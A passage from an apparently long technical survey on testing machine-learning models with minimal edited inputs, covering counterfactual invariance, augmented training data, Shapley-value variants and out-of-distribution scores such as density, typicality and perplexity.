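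A name can also suggest social class. Suppose that being perceived as black lowers the reply rate by 3 percentage points and being perceived as working-class lowers it by 2. The gap is 5 points if the black applicant's name also suggests a lower class than the white applicant's, 3 if the names suggest the same class, and 1 if the black applicant's name suggests a higher class. A study with a single pair of names would report one of these figures as the effect of race. Survey researchers use the term *information equivalence* for the requirement that such a cue change the reader's beliefs only about the intended attribute.

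Whether class counts as a side effect depends on how the employer infers it. If the name suggests a class directly, as names can within one racial group, it influences the employer without going through perceived race, which violates M2. If the employer infers class from race, they are treating the applicant differently because of perceived race, so this is part of the effect.

The same difficulty arises when a language model screens the applications. The model has learned from text in which names, race and class go together, so changing the name can change the class it infers as well as the race. Comparing the text of the two applications will not reveal this, because only the name differs. A researcher can use many names with different class associations, or state the applicant's background in both applications. Stating the background helps only if the model gives it more weight than the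 name when inferring class.

### Features that cannot be separated

One objection to isolating the effect of race is that race does not exist apart from the things that come with it. Suk and Lyu cite Sen and Wasow's description of race as a "bundle of sticks", and others have objected that perceived race captures only part of that bundle. Suk and Lyu respond by studying the individual components. For example, about 27% more males than females correctly answered a basketball question on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Suk and Lyu suggest asking how a girl would have done with the exposure to sport that is typical of boys, instead of how she would have done as a boy.

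They build on a method that splits a treatment into components that act by different routes, as one might split a cigarette into nicotine and everything else. The effect of one component is the change it produces while the other stays fixed:

E[Y(a = 1, b)] − E[Y(a = 0, b)]

In the review example, a is positivity and b is length. The researcher needs a negative and a positive review at each of two lengths. At 100 words, the negative review scores 2 and the positive one scores 5. At 150 words, they score 3 and 6. Positivity adds 3 at either length. The method requires that each component can change without the other, and positivity and length can because a writer can praise a film briefly.

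An edit can't always change one feature alone. Nobody can raise total cholesterol while keeping both HDL and LDL as they were, because the total consists of them. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses the idea of a fat-handed intervention, which changes more than one variable, to explain how a mechanism relates to its parts without saying that one causes the other. On this view, changing the whole also changes a part because the part belongs to the whole, and better technique would not prevent it. Similarly, words of praise are part of what makes a review positive, so it would be a mistake to adjust for them as a side effect.

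Researchers disagree about whether such a composite variable has an effect of its own. Critics of studies on obesity and mortality objected that the effect of body mass index is undefined because different ways of changing it may have different consequences. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* argues in response that the index is a crude stand-in for a set of factors whose effect is well defined even if they are hard to measure. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* doubts that anyone will find a definition of a well-defined intervention rigorous enough to settle the matter.

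A minimal-edit test can avoid part of this dispute, because the effect of replacing one exact text with another is defined whatever the researcher calls the difference. When the features can't be separated, or haven't been, the test can still support a claim about the combined change, such as "rewriting reviews with this instruction raises the score by 4". If the researcher makes the change in several ways, the test can also support a range of effects, which is one of the answers that Spirtes and Scheines recommend for ambiguous manipulations. In the review example, the range from 3 to 4 at least shows that every version tried raised the score. In the cholesterol example, the range from 0.1 to 0.8 includes the overall rate of 0.48, so the effect of "medium total cholesterol" doesn't even have a definite direction.

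## When should an edit leave a model's answer unchanged?

Some minimal edits should have no effect on a model's answer. If a researcher changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review, a classifier that judges whether the review is positive should give the same answer as before. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property a model needs in order to pass every test of this kind. Let Z be a factor that should not influence the prediction, such as the cuisine, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

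f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

The equation must hold for individual texts, except for a set with probability zero. A contrast pair tests it for one text, if the edited version approximates X(z′) well. Whether a model should be invariant to Z is a judgement about the task. For example, Veitch and colleagues note that using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable in one application but not in another.

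### The part of the input that Z does not affect

Suppose a shopping website wants to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts according to their causes and effects:

- Sentiment has no effect on one part, e.g. how clearly the reviewer describes the product.
- Sentiment affects another part that has no effect on the votes. The choice between "great shoes" and "bad shoes" might be like this.
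- Sentiment affects the remaining part, which in turn affects the votes. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful.

They prove that, when Z is discrete, a model is invariant exactly when its output depends only on the part that Z does not affect. So an invariant model must ignore length and detail as well as "great", even though detail makes reviews more helpful. In an extreme case, nothing useful remains. Suppose a text's only feature appears exactly when the label and Z are both 1. If the feature is present, the label must be 1, but an invariant model can't use it, because the feature would have been absent had Z been 0.

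### What invariance implies about ordinary data

Researchers often can't produce X(z′), so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be checked on ordinary data that includes Z. The right condition depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

In a film review, the label causes the text, because the reviewer's rating shapes what they write. The film's genre may be correlated with the rating because of a common cause (confounding), e.g. if fans of romantic comedies rate all films generously. It may also be correlated because of selection, e.g. if the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films get that many. Suppose that 80% of the romantic comedies and 40% of the horror films have high ratings. A classifier that reads only the reviewer's verdict, and is always right, predicts "high" for 80% of the romantic comedies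 and 40% of the horror films. Its predictions are correlated with genre, even though changing the genre would never change them. But among films with the same rating, it makes the same predictions for both genres, which is the condition an invariant model has to meet.

With helpfulness votes, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Suppose half of all reviews are clear and, independently, half are about books. Book reviews are always positive and the others always negative. Readers vote a review helpful if it is clear or about a book, but the text doesn't reveal the type of product. A model that uses only clarity predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. Among the reviews that readers voted helpful, however, it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive ones and all of the negative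 ones. A test that compares only reviews with the same label would wrongly count this difference against the model.

The advice reverses when reviews are selectively removed from the data. Suppose readers vote only for clear reviews, and the website deletes negative reviews that got no votes. All the remaining negative reviews are clear, but only half of the positive ones are. The same model's predictions now correlate with sentiment overall, but not among reviews with the same label.

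| What causes what | Why Z and the label go together | An invariant model's predictions are independent of Z |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding or selection | among inputs with the same label |
| Text causes label | Confounding only | overall |
| Text causes label | Selection only, and Z does not affect the label through the text | among inputs with the same label |

Researchers on algorithmic fairness call independence overall "demographic parity" and independence given the label "equalized odds". A model generally can't satisfy both.

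### Training models to meet the condition

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In an artificial test, they attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews. The choice of ending, Z, matched the label (a high or low rating) in only 30% of the training reviews, so a model could use it to guess the rating. Swapping the endings gives the exact counterfactual text, because Z affects nothing else. The rating causes the text here, so the appropriate penalty compares reviews with the same label. With this penalty, swapping the endings flipped 1.4% of predictions. With the other penalty, the best result was 2.8%, and strong versions also reduced accuracy.

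They then took sentiment as Z and edited reviews by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones, and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure again made predictions less sensitive to the edits. When the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, a case where the label causes the text, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test because a randomly chosen adjective may not fit its sentence, and a model could respond to the poor fit.

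The matching penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and the label changed after training. In the training data for helpfulness, positive reviews were mostly unhelpful. On data where this association was strongly reversed, models without a penalty did worse than guessing. Models with the matching penalty did better, but lost some accuracy on data like the training set. In another experiment, on pairs of sentences, too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer to every input. Its answers never flipped, but it was useless, so a low rate of flips means little unless the model is also accurate.

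### Equal averages can hide individual changes

A model can meet the condition and still respond to every change of Z. Suppose the output is Z XOR W, which is 1 when exactly one of Z and W is 1, and W is a fair coin independent of Z. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses this construction in a proof. For example, a model that screens job applications might accept only women from college A and men from college B. Half of the applicants of each gender went to each college.

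| Gender | College | Decision | Decision if only gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | A | Accept | Reject |
| Woman | B | Reject | Accept |
| Man | A | Reject | Accept |
| Man | B | Accept | Reject |

The model accepts 50% of women and 50% of men, so its decisions are statistically independent of gender. But if any applicant's gender were changed and their college kept the same, the model would reverse its decision, and a single contrast pair is enough to reveal this.

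A researcher with many contrast pairs could still miss discrimination by averaging the changes in the model's decisions. If changing women to men turns half of the decisions from "accept" to "reject" and the other half from "reject" to "accept", the average change is zero. The researcher has to count the flips or average the absolute sizes of the changes instead. If the model's answers vary randomly, some pairs will flip by chance. Studies that send each employer just one version of an application can only compare averages, so they would miss this kind of discrimination.

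Equal averages can conceal many individual changes. For a two-valued output, Fawkes and Evans sort cases into four types: those that always get 0, those that always get 1, those whose output copies Z and those whose output reverses it. Data on Z and the output don't reveal how common each type is. If the model accepts a share q of applicants of each gender, their formula implies that the share of decisions that would flip can be anything from 0 to 2·min(q, 1 − q). At an acceptance rate of 50%, the range is 0 to 100%, so the independence condition alone gives no bound. A low acceptance rate does give one. At 10%, the range is 0 to 20%.

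Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for discrete variables, the exactly invariant causal models take up zero volume among those that meet the independence conditions. Kinney and Watson's objection to arguments from zero volume applies here too, and training doesn't pick models at random. A flip rate of 1.4% may be good enough, even though it isn't exact invariance. The penalties reduced flips in Veitch and colleagues' experiments, but the condition doesn't guarantee that they will elsewhere.

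In almost all discrete causal models, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, the only invariant functions are constant. So if gender affects everything in an application to some degree, an invariant screening model would have to give every application the same output. But this result depends on how we divide the input into variables. In the experiment with meaningless endings, Z affects the text as a whole, so treating the text as one variable would suggest that only a constant model can be invariant. If each word is a separate variable, an invariant model can use all the words that never carry an ending.

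### When the condition needs further assumptions

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the part of the input Z does not affect must also be statistically independent of Z (or, when the label causes the text, independent among inputs with the same label). The example with book reviews met this requirement only because the text didn't reveal the type of product. Real book reviews mention books, so a model could use the type of product. It would still be invariant to sentiment, because changing a review's sentiment doesn't change the product being reviewed. But book reviews are more positive in the example, so the model's predictions would correlate with sentiment and fail the condition. Training with the penalty would then discard useful information.

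Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, give a sufficient condition for a weaker kind of invariance. They require only that, among cases with the same observed features, the predictions would have the same *distribution* whatever the value of Z. The screening model above satisfies this definition, but only if college is not among the observed features. Their proof assumes that the researcher knows the causal graph and that the observed values determine the background variables. Quinzan and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, and that observational data generally can't show whether a model is invariant. A researcher who can edit inputs and run the model isn't limited to observational data, but needs edits that are faithful to X(z′).

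### Does training on edited pairs produce invariance?

Researchers can also train a model on edited inputs. One way is to change Z, keep the label and teach the model to give both versions the same answer. Kaushik and colleagues instead trained on revisions that reversed the label but kept words such as "horror", which can teach a model to ignore those words without anyone having to list them.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that the same mechanism can make a model ignore words that matter. In their example, the first sentence describes two children eating a pizza, and the second says the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence turns entailment into contradiction. The word "two" now appears under both labels, so training on both examples does not teach a model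 to use it. The model may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

They prove that, for a simple linear model, training on such incomplete edits can be worse than training on no edits at all. In their setting, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal (measured by the squared distance between the class averages). They then trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on sets of 1,400 sentence pairs from SNLI, each with 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. The table shows percentage accuracy on different types of edit, averaged over five runs.

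| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: quantity changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | **79.7** | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | **79.3** | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit improved accuracy on that type and reduced it on the others. The standard deviation between runs was up to 5 points. Some of the gaps are small by comparison, but the drop from 69.3 to 55.0 is not. Broader edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better. Mixing more types of edit, with the number of examples held fixed, also improved accuracy on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from more varied sources.

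Edits can strengthen an association that they should remove. In SNLI, words such as "not" often go with contradiction, and the workers' edits made them do so more strongly. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on edited ones. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found no advantage in training on edited data over a similar amount of ordinary data.

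Less minimal edits may make better training data, though they would be a drawback in a contrast pair. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a program to make looser changes to film reviews. Models trained on these did better than models trained on the workers' revisions in most tests on reviews from other sources.

### Averaging over edits instead of retraining

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each input when it arrives, without changing the model. In one task, a language model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the user says they think it is correct, think it is incorrect or are unsure. The method creates all three versions of the input, runs the model on each and averages the three probabilities. The user's opinion doesn't affect the average, because the method creates the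 same three versions whichever opinion the user gave.

To test this, Matton and colleagues trained six small open models on data in which the user's opinion strongly predicted the label, then reversed the association. They measured how often a model rated a correct solution above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. Averaging raised the models' mean result from 0.06 to 0.70, about the same as models trained on balanced data (0.69). For models without special training, it raised the result from 0.11 to 0.61. On a second task, telling attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, averaging over gender raised the score of the specially trained models from 0.27 to 0.91, but raised the score of those without special training only from 0.76 to 0.79.

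Averaging can distort the probabilities even when it ranks the solutions well. Suppose a solution should get a probability of 73%, but the user's opinion pushes the model's estimate up to 98% or down to 12%. The average is 55%, which is too close to 50%. Matton and colleagues therefore also tried weighting each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. This gave better probabilities in some settings and worse ones in others.

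The method requires the user to know in advance which cue to vary. It does not change the model's own reliance on the cue, so a contrast pair given directly to the model would still show that reliance. The method also assumes that every edited version resembles the training data. If one version is so unfamiliar that the model's answer is arbitrary, that answer is still included in the average.

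## Why are answers to unfamiliar inputs hard to interpret?

A model gives an answer to every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Training pushes the model towards the correct labels for the training examples, and the model usually labels similar inputs correctly too. For an unfamiliar input, the training data may be consistent with several answers, in which case the model's answer depends on something other than that data.

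### Familiar cues in new combinations

The *joint support* of a set of features consists of the combinations of values that occur in the training data. A classifier trained on natural photographs of cats and elephants has seen both shapes and both textures, but a cat's shape with an elephant's skin lies outside the joint support, as cue-conflict stimuli do by design. (A large collection of photographs may contain a few exceptions, such as plush elephants.)

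The following four rules agree on every natural photograph and disagree on the hybrids.

| The classifier answers "cat" if it finds | Natural cat | Natural elephant | Cat shape, elephant skin | Elephant shape, cat fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat's shape | cat | elephant | cat | elephant |
| cat fur | cat | elephant | elephant | cat |
| both | cat | elephant | elephant | elephant |
| either | cat | elephant | cat | cat |

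The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of classes. With three shapes, three colours and three labels, as in the square table of Scimeca and colleagues, there are nine combinations of shape and colour. The training data determine the labels of the three on the diagonal. Each of the other six could get any of the three labels, so 3⁶ = 729 rules fit the data perfectly.

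The rule a network learns also depends on its architecture, the training algorithm and the *random seed*, which typically determines its initial weights and the order of the training examples. The result can still be consistent, as it was for Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks followed colour even though nothing in the labels favoured it.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training domain. The paper relates this to what statisticians call a lack of *positivity*, meaning that some combinations of features never occur.

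One experiment compared 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of those images. A researcher who tested a single copy on pixelated images could easily mistake an effect of the seed for a property of the architecture.

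The seed also affected the results of a minimal-edit test for gender bias in language models. The test compared template sentences that differed only in a gendered word, and measured how strongly the change in output correlated with the share of women in different occupations. Depending on the seed, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on one task and from 0.26 to 0.51 on another. The edited sentences were not especially strange, so a model's reliance on a cue can depend on the seed even when inputs look natural.

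A contrast pair still gives a correct result for the model tested, but to draw a conclusion about an architecture or a training set, researchers need to repeat the test on models trained with different seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) make a similar correction in medical imaging by including variation between seeds in a statistical test of whether one model outperforms another.

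### Removing features, with and without retraining

Researchers can test which pixels a classifier uses by blanking some out and measuring how much its accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that accuracy can fall because the missing pixels carried information, or because a mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data. Their method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes pixels from both the training and test images and trains new models from scratch on the modified training images.

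ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original model could not use it in that form.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain. In their test on artificial data, retraining changed the result. The data had 16 features, four of which carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, beginning with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this order look like a good ranking of the features. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they reached the informative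 features.

However, the fall without retraining was only partly an artefact. In this dataset, a large random disturbance affects all 16 features. If feature A is the signal plus the disturbance and feature B is the disturbance alone, a model can recover the signal by computing A − B. Setting B to a constant ruins this calculation, even though B reveals nothing about the label on its own. A linear model fitted to all 16 features uses the uninformative ones in this way, while a model retrained without them can cancel the disturbance by comparing the informative features with one another. Finding out what the original model needs therefore requires testing it without retraining, because retraining shows only what some model could achieve with the features that are left.

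### What the model could have learned

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the cause of such a drop is clear. If a researcher replaces some features in the input to a given trained model and the output changes, the replacement caused the change. Training on such inputs might have led to a different response, but it would also have produced a different model from the one being tested.

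Their own objection is that people can misread the result. Someone who reads that a word was "important" expects the result to show how the model has learned to treat that word as evidence. With off-manifold inputs, the result can instead depend on the random seed and on the model's *prior*, the tendencies built into it by its design and training settings.

Their example is a version of BERT that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and records the fall in confidence. Each input has only one word, so every replacement produces the same input, a lone mask token. The sentiment data never include this input. (BERT meets mask tokens in its earlier general training, but there its task is to guess the hidden word, which gives it no reason to treat the token as positive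 or negative.) Suppose that three seeds produce models that agree on every word in the data:

| Seed | Probability of "positive" for "excellent" | Probability of "positive" for the mask token | Measured importance of "excellent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

All three models have learned the same thing about "excellent", but its measured importance varies from 0.05 to 0.85 because they respond differently to the mask token. Each number is still the correct effect of replacing "excellent" with the mask token in that model, so the two objections are compatible with the causal reading of a contrast pair.

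### Training on inputs with missing words

Hase and colleagues propose making damaged inputs familiar to the model by training on them. For every input in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens (words or parts of words). This method, which they call *counterfactual training*, reduced accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

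Counterfactual training also made the models much less sensitive to missing words. When Hase and colleagues randomly removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from SNLI's sentence pairs, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher after counterfactual training than after ordinary training. With ordinary training, accuracy also depended on how the researchers removed tokens. On film-review sentences, it was up to 10.45 points lower when they set a token's numerical representation to zero than when they used the mask token. On SNLI, counterfactual training almost eliminated the differences between methods.

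Counterfactual training also changed measurements of word importance. Hase and colleagues searched at random for sets of words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, removing the best sets they found reduced confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models and by 31.6 points in counterfactually trained ones. They take this as evidence that strange inputs inflate the ordinary figure. But counterfactual training rewards a model for answering correctly from a fragment, so the model may also learn to depend less on any particular word. In that case, part of the difference reflects a real change in how much the model relies on those words. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that the training may not completely remove the influence of the seed and the prior.

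Training with hidden information can reduce performance more in other settings. In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) trained networks to play Connect Four while hiding the colours of a random share of the pieces. The networks then played with all colours visible against a search program that could simulate 1,000 games. A network that had always seen every colour won 93.6% of its games, compared with 66.0% for a network trained with up to half of the colours hidden and 46.9% for one trained with up to all of them hidden.

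This remedy is harder to apply to cue conflicts. A review with missing words can often keep its label, but an image of a cat with an elephant's skin has no obvious label. Training a model to call such images "cat" would teach it to rely on shape, which would change the reliance that the test was supposed to measure.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

The same dispute arises over how to calculate the credit that Shapley values give each feature. When only some features, S, are known, the researcher has to fill in the rest. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, distinguish two ways of doing this:

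Off-manifold: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′_rest)]

On-manifold: v(S) = E[f(X′) | X′_S = x_S]

Here x is the input to explain and X′ is a random example from the data. The off-manifold version combines the known features of x with the remaining features of any example, which can produce impossible inputs, such as someone under 16 with a driving licence (Rozenfeld, 2024, *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*). The on-manifold version uses only examples that share the known features.

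The four cat classifiers show what each version can detect. Suppose they output 1 for "cat" and 0 for "elephant", and half of the training images show cats and half show elephants. For a natural image of a cat, the credit to divide is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

On the manifold, a cat's shape always comes with cat fur, so the two features share the credit equally and each gets 1/4. This holds for all four classifiers. Off the manifold, the credit for shape is

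1/4 + [f(cat shape, elephant skin) − f(elephant shape, cat fur)]/4

and texture gets the rest.

| The classifier answers "cat" if it finds | On-manifold credit (shape, texture) | Off-manifold credit (shape, texture) |
|---|---|---|
| a cat's shape | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| cat fur | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| both | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| either | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In the top row, the on-manifold calculation gives texture half the credit even though the classifier ignores texture, which is the result Janzing and colleagues objected to. The off-manifold calculation gives texture no credit, but only because it includes the classifier's answers to the two hybrids, so the credit depends on the seed if those answers do.

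In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real health data. They trained a linear model to use people's age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement to predict whether those people would die within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit when the researchers included it in the on-manifold calculation, because it correlates with the features that the model did use. Rozenfeld gives a formula for a simple case. If two standardised features have correlation ρ and the model is f = βx₂, the unused feature x₁ gets a credit of ρβx₁/2. With ρ = 0.8 and β = x₁ = 1, the credit is 0.4.

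Rozenfeld concludes that the on-manifold approach treats correlation as causation and is unsound, while strange inputs are a practical problem that researchers can often reduce. Frye and colleagues take the opposite view and call off-manifold evaluation "garbage-in-garbage-out", because it runs the model on inputs it was never trained to handle sensibly.

One of their experiments supports this concern in a slightly different way. They generated data in which 20 features are all noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A program learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, so a correct explanation of its answer should give the most credit to those five features. The off-manifold explanations, which combine features from different examples, failed to do so in a quarter of cases when there was little noise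 and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. Combining features this way mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, so the calculation itself creates outliers. The program was arguably right to flag these inputs as odd, but doing so distorted the credit.

Searches for important features can have the same problem. Wäldchen and colleagues discuss methods that look for the smallest set of pixels that keeps an image classified as "bird" when the other pixels are random. For one photograph, the selected pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the original, so the edit gave the classifier a new reason to answer "bird".

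### When off-manifold behaviour matters

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two kinds of Shapley value depends on the purpose. They simulated patients' responses to a drug that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. A model that uses few features may use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the one that affects the response. On-manifold values spread the credit across the group and identified more of the 40 genes than the other kind did. This helps a biologist studying a disease who wants to know which genes to test next and doesn't care which ones the model used.

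A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the lender's model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a model on records from a lending website and ranked each applicant's features by how much each contributed to the prediction, according to an on-manifold and an off-manifold method. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the off-manifold ranking. But the test favours that ranking because the test, like the off-manifold method, changes one feature without adjusting the others. A real applicant who earns more may also borrow less or open another account.

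On-manifold values can also show something that off-manifold values do not. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the sex input. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its off-manifold credit for sex was zero. That zero accurately describes how the network uses the sex input. It does not mean that the predictions no longer differed between men and women, since the network could infer sex from other features.

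A model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs matters only if it will receive such inputs. If a lender's records never contain a 15-year-old with a driving licence, the model's answer to that combination affects no one. But a typing error could produce one, and the model would still return a decision. An applicant might also enter an unusual combination to manipulate the model. The lender could not predict these decisions from an explanation that uses only familiar inputs, because two models can agree on all of those inputs and still make opposite decisions about an unusual application.

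## How can one tell whether an edited input still resembles the training data?

Researchers can score an edited input's resemblance to the training data in several ways. The scores differ partly because they target different properties:

- *Density*: how heavily the training distribution concentrates around the input.
- *Support*: whether the process behind the training data could produce the input at all.
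- *Familiarity to the model*: whether the model's internal representation of the input is close to its representations of training inputs.
- *Plausibility*: whether people would take the input for an ordinary photograph or text.

An image can have some of these properties without the others. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on photographs of cats, aeroplanes and trucks, then gave it photographs of dogs. The training data contained no dogs, so a dog lies outside the support. But photographs of dogs look normal to people, and the classifier's representations of dogs overlapped with those of cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. A generative model trained on the same photographs might give a dog on a plain background a higher density than a cat in a cluttered kitchen.

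Support is the hardest of the four to check. A finite sample doesn't show which other images could occur, and *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to a dataset gives every possible image a density above zero. Researchers can list which combinations of named features such as shape and texture occur, but they need other measures for whole images and texts.

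### Density under a generative model

Many generative models can compute a density for any input, but a high density does not show that the input resembles the training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They report density in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits, which makes the density of the house-number photographs about 2^3300 times as high. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than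 house numbers.

The pattern seems to come from models' general tendency to give simple images high density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by density under several types of model. One model's ranking correlated at 0.90 with how well each image compresses as a JPEG. Even when they trained a model on a single complicated photograph, its ranking correlated at about 0.95 with that of a model trained on the full training set. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in a newer type of generator. A density score would therefore tend to favour an edit that blurs or blanks out part of a photograph over one that adds fine texture. The silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues considered too unlike photographs for a fair test would probably receive very high density scores.

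The difficulty would remain even with a perfect generative model, because the exact density depends on how one describes the data. Suppose a dataset consists of squares with sides of 1 to 3 cm, all lengths equally likely. Every square has a density of 1/2 when measured by side length. When measured by area A, the density is 1/(4√A), which is 1/4 for the smallest square and 1/12 for the largest. The smallest square now looks three times as normal as the largest, although the squares are the same. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any pattern of densities. Pixel values are also just one way to describe a scene, and cameras and image software affect them.

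### Typicality

An input can have high density and still be rare. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is billions of times less probable, but there are so many of these sequences that about 13% of attempts produce one.

A typicality test therefore flags densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. In the version from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, a batch of M inputs fails if

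| (1/M) · Σ −log p(x_m) − H | > ε

Here H is the average of −log p over the training data, and random batches of held-out data determine the threshold ε. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The test failed when images from another dataset had densities similar to those of the training data. For example, with one model trained on pictures of clothing, it flagged 5% of batches of 25 new clothing pictures but only 1% of batches of 25 pictures of letters.

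The coin example also shows why passing the test is weak evidence. Ten tails followed by ninety heads has the same probability as any other sequence with ten tails, so it passes despite its obvious pattern. Likewise, an edited image can pass if it is about as complex as a normal photograph, however odd its content. Testing in batches also doesn't reveal which edited inputs are strange. Finally, typicality depends on the choice of coordinates, as density does.

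### Perplexity

For text, the usual score is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts each token from those before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token_t | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 1/20. Ross and colleagues used a similar check to test whether their edited film reviews were still fluent.

Perplexity averages over every token in a text, so it can hide a small edit. If an edit to a 200-token review makes one token a thousand times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, the perplexity rises by only 3.5%. Comparing the probabilities around the edit is more informative. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee natural text, since Lu and colleagues note that language models can give high likelihood to repetitive strings with little meaning. Le Lan and Dinh add that probabilities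 for text depend on arbitrary choices such as how to divide it into tokens. High perplexity can also mislead, because a language model that has memorised a published test item will give even a natural edit a low probability compared with the original.

### Distance in the model's own features

Familiarity to the model under test requires a measure that uses the model itself. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the input's features e(x), usually taken from the layer before the output, with the average features μ_c of each class c:

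distance(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary in the training data, so a deviation counts for more where the training inputs vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 1 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 16.

In the experiment with dogs, a randomly chosen dog was farther away than a randomly chosen image of a trained class only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because they want to detect inputs from a different source. But the distance may still measure familiarity correctly, since the classifier represents dogs much as it represents cats.

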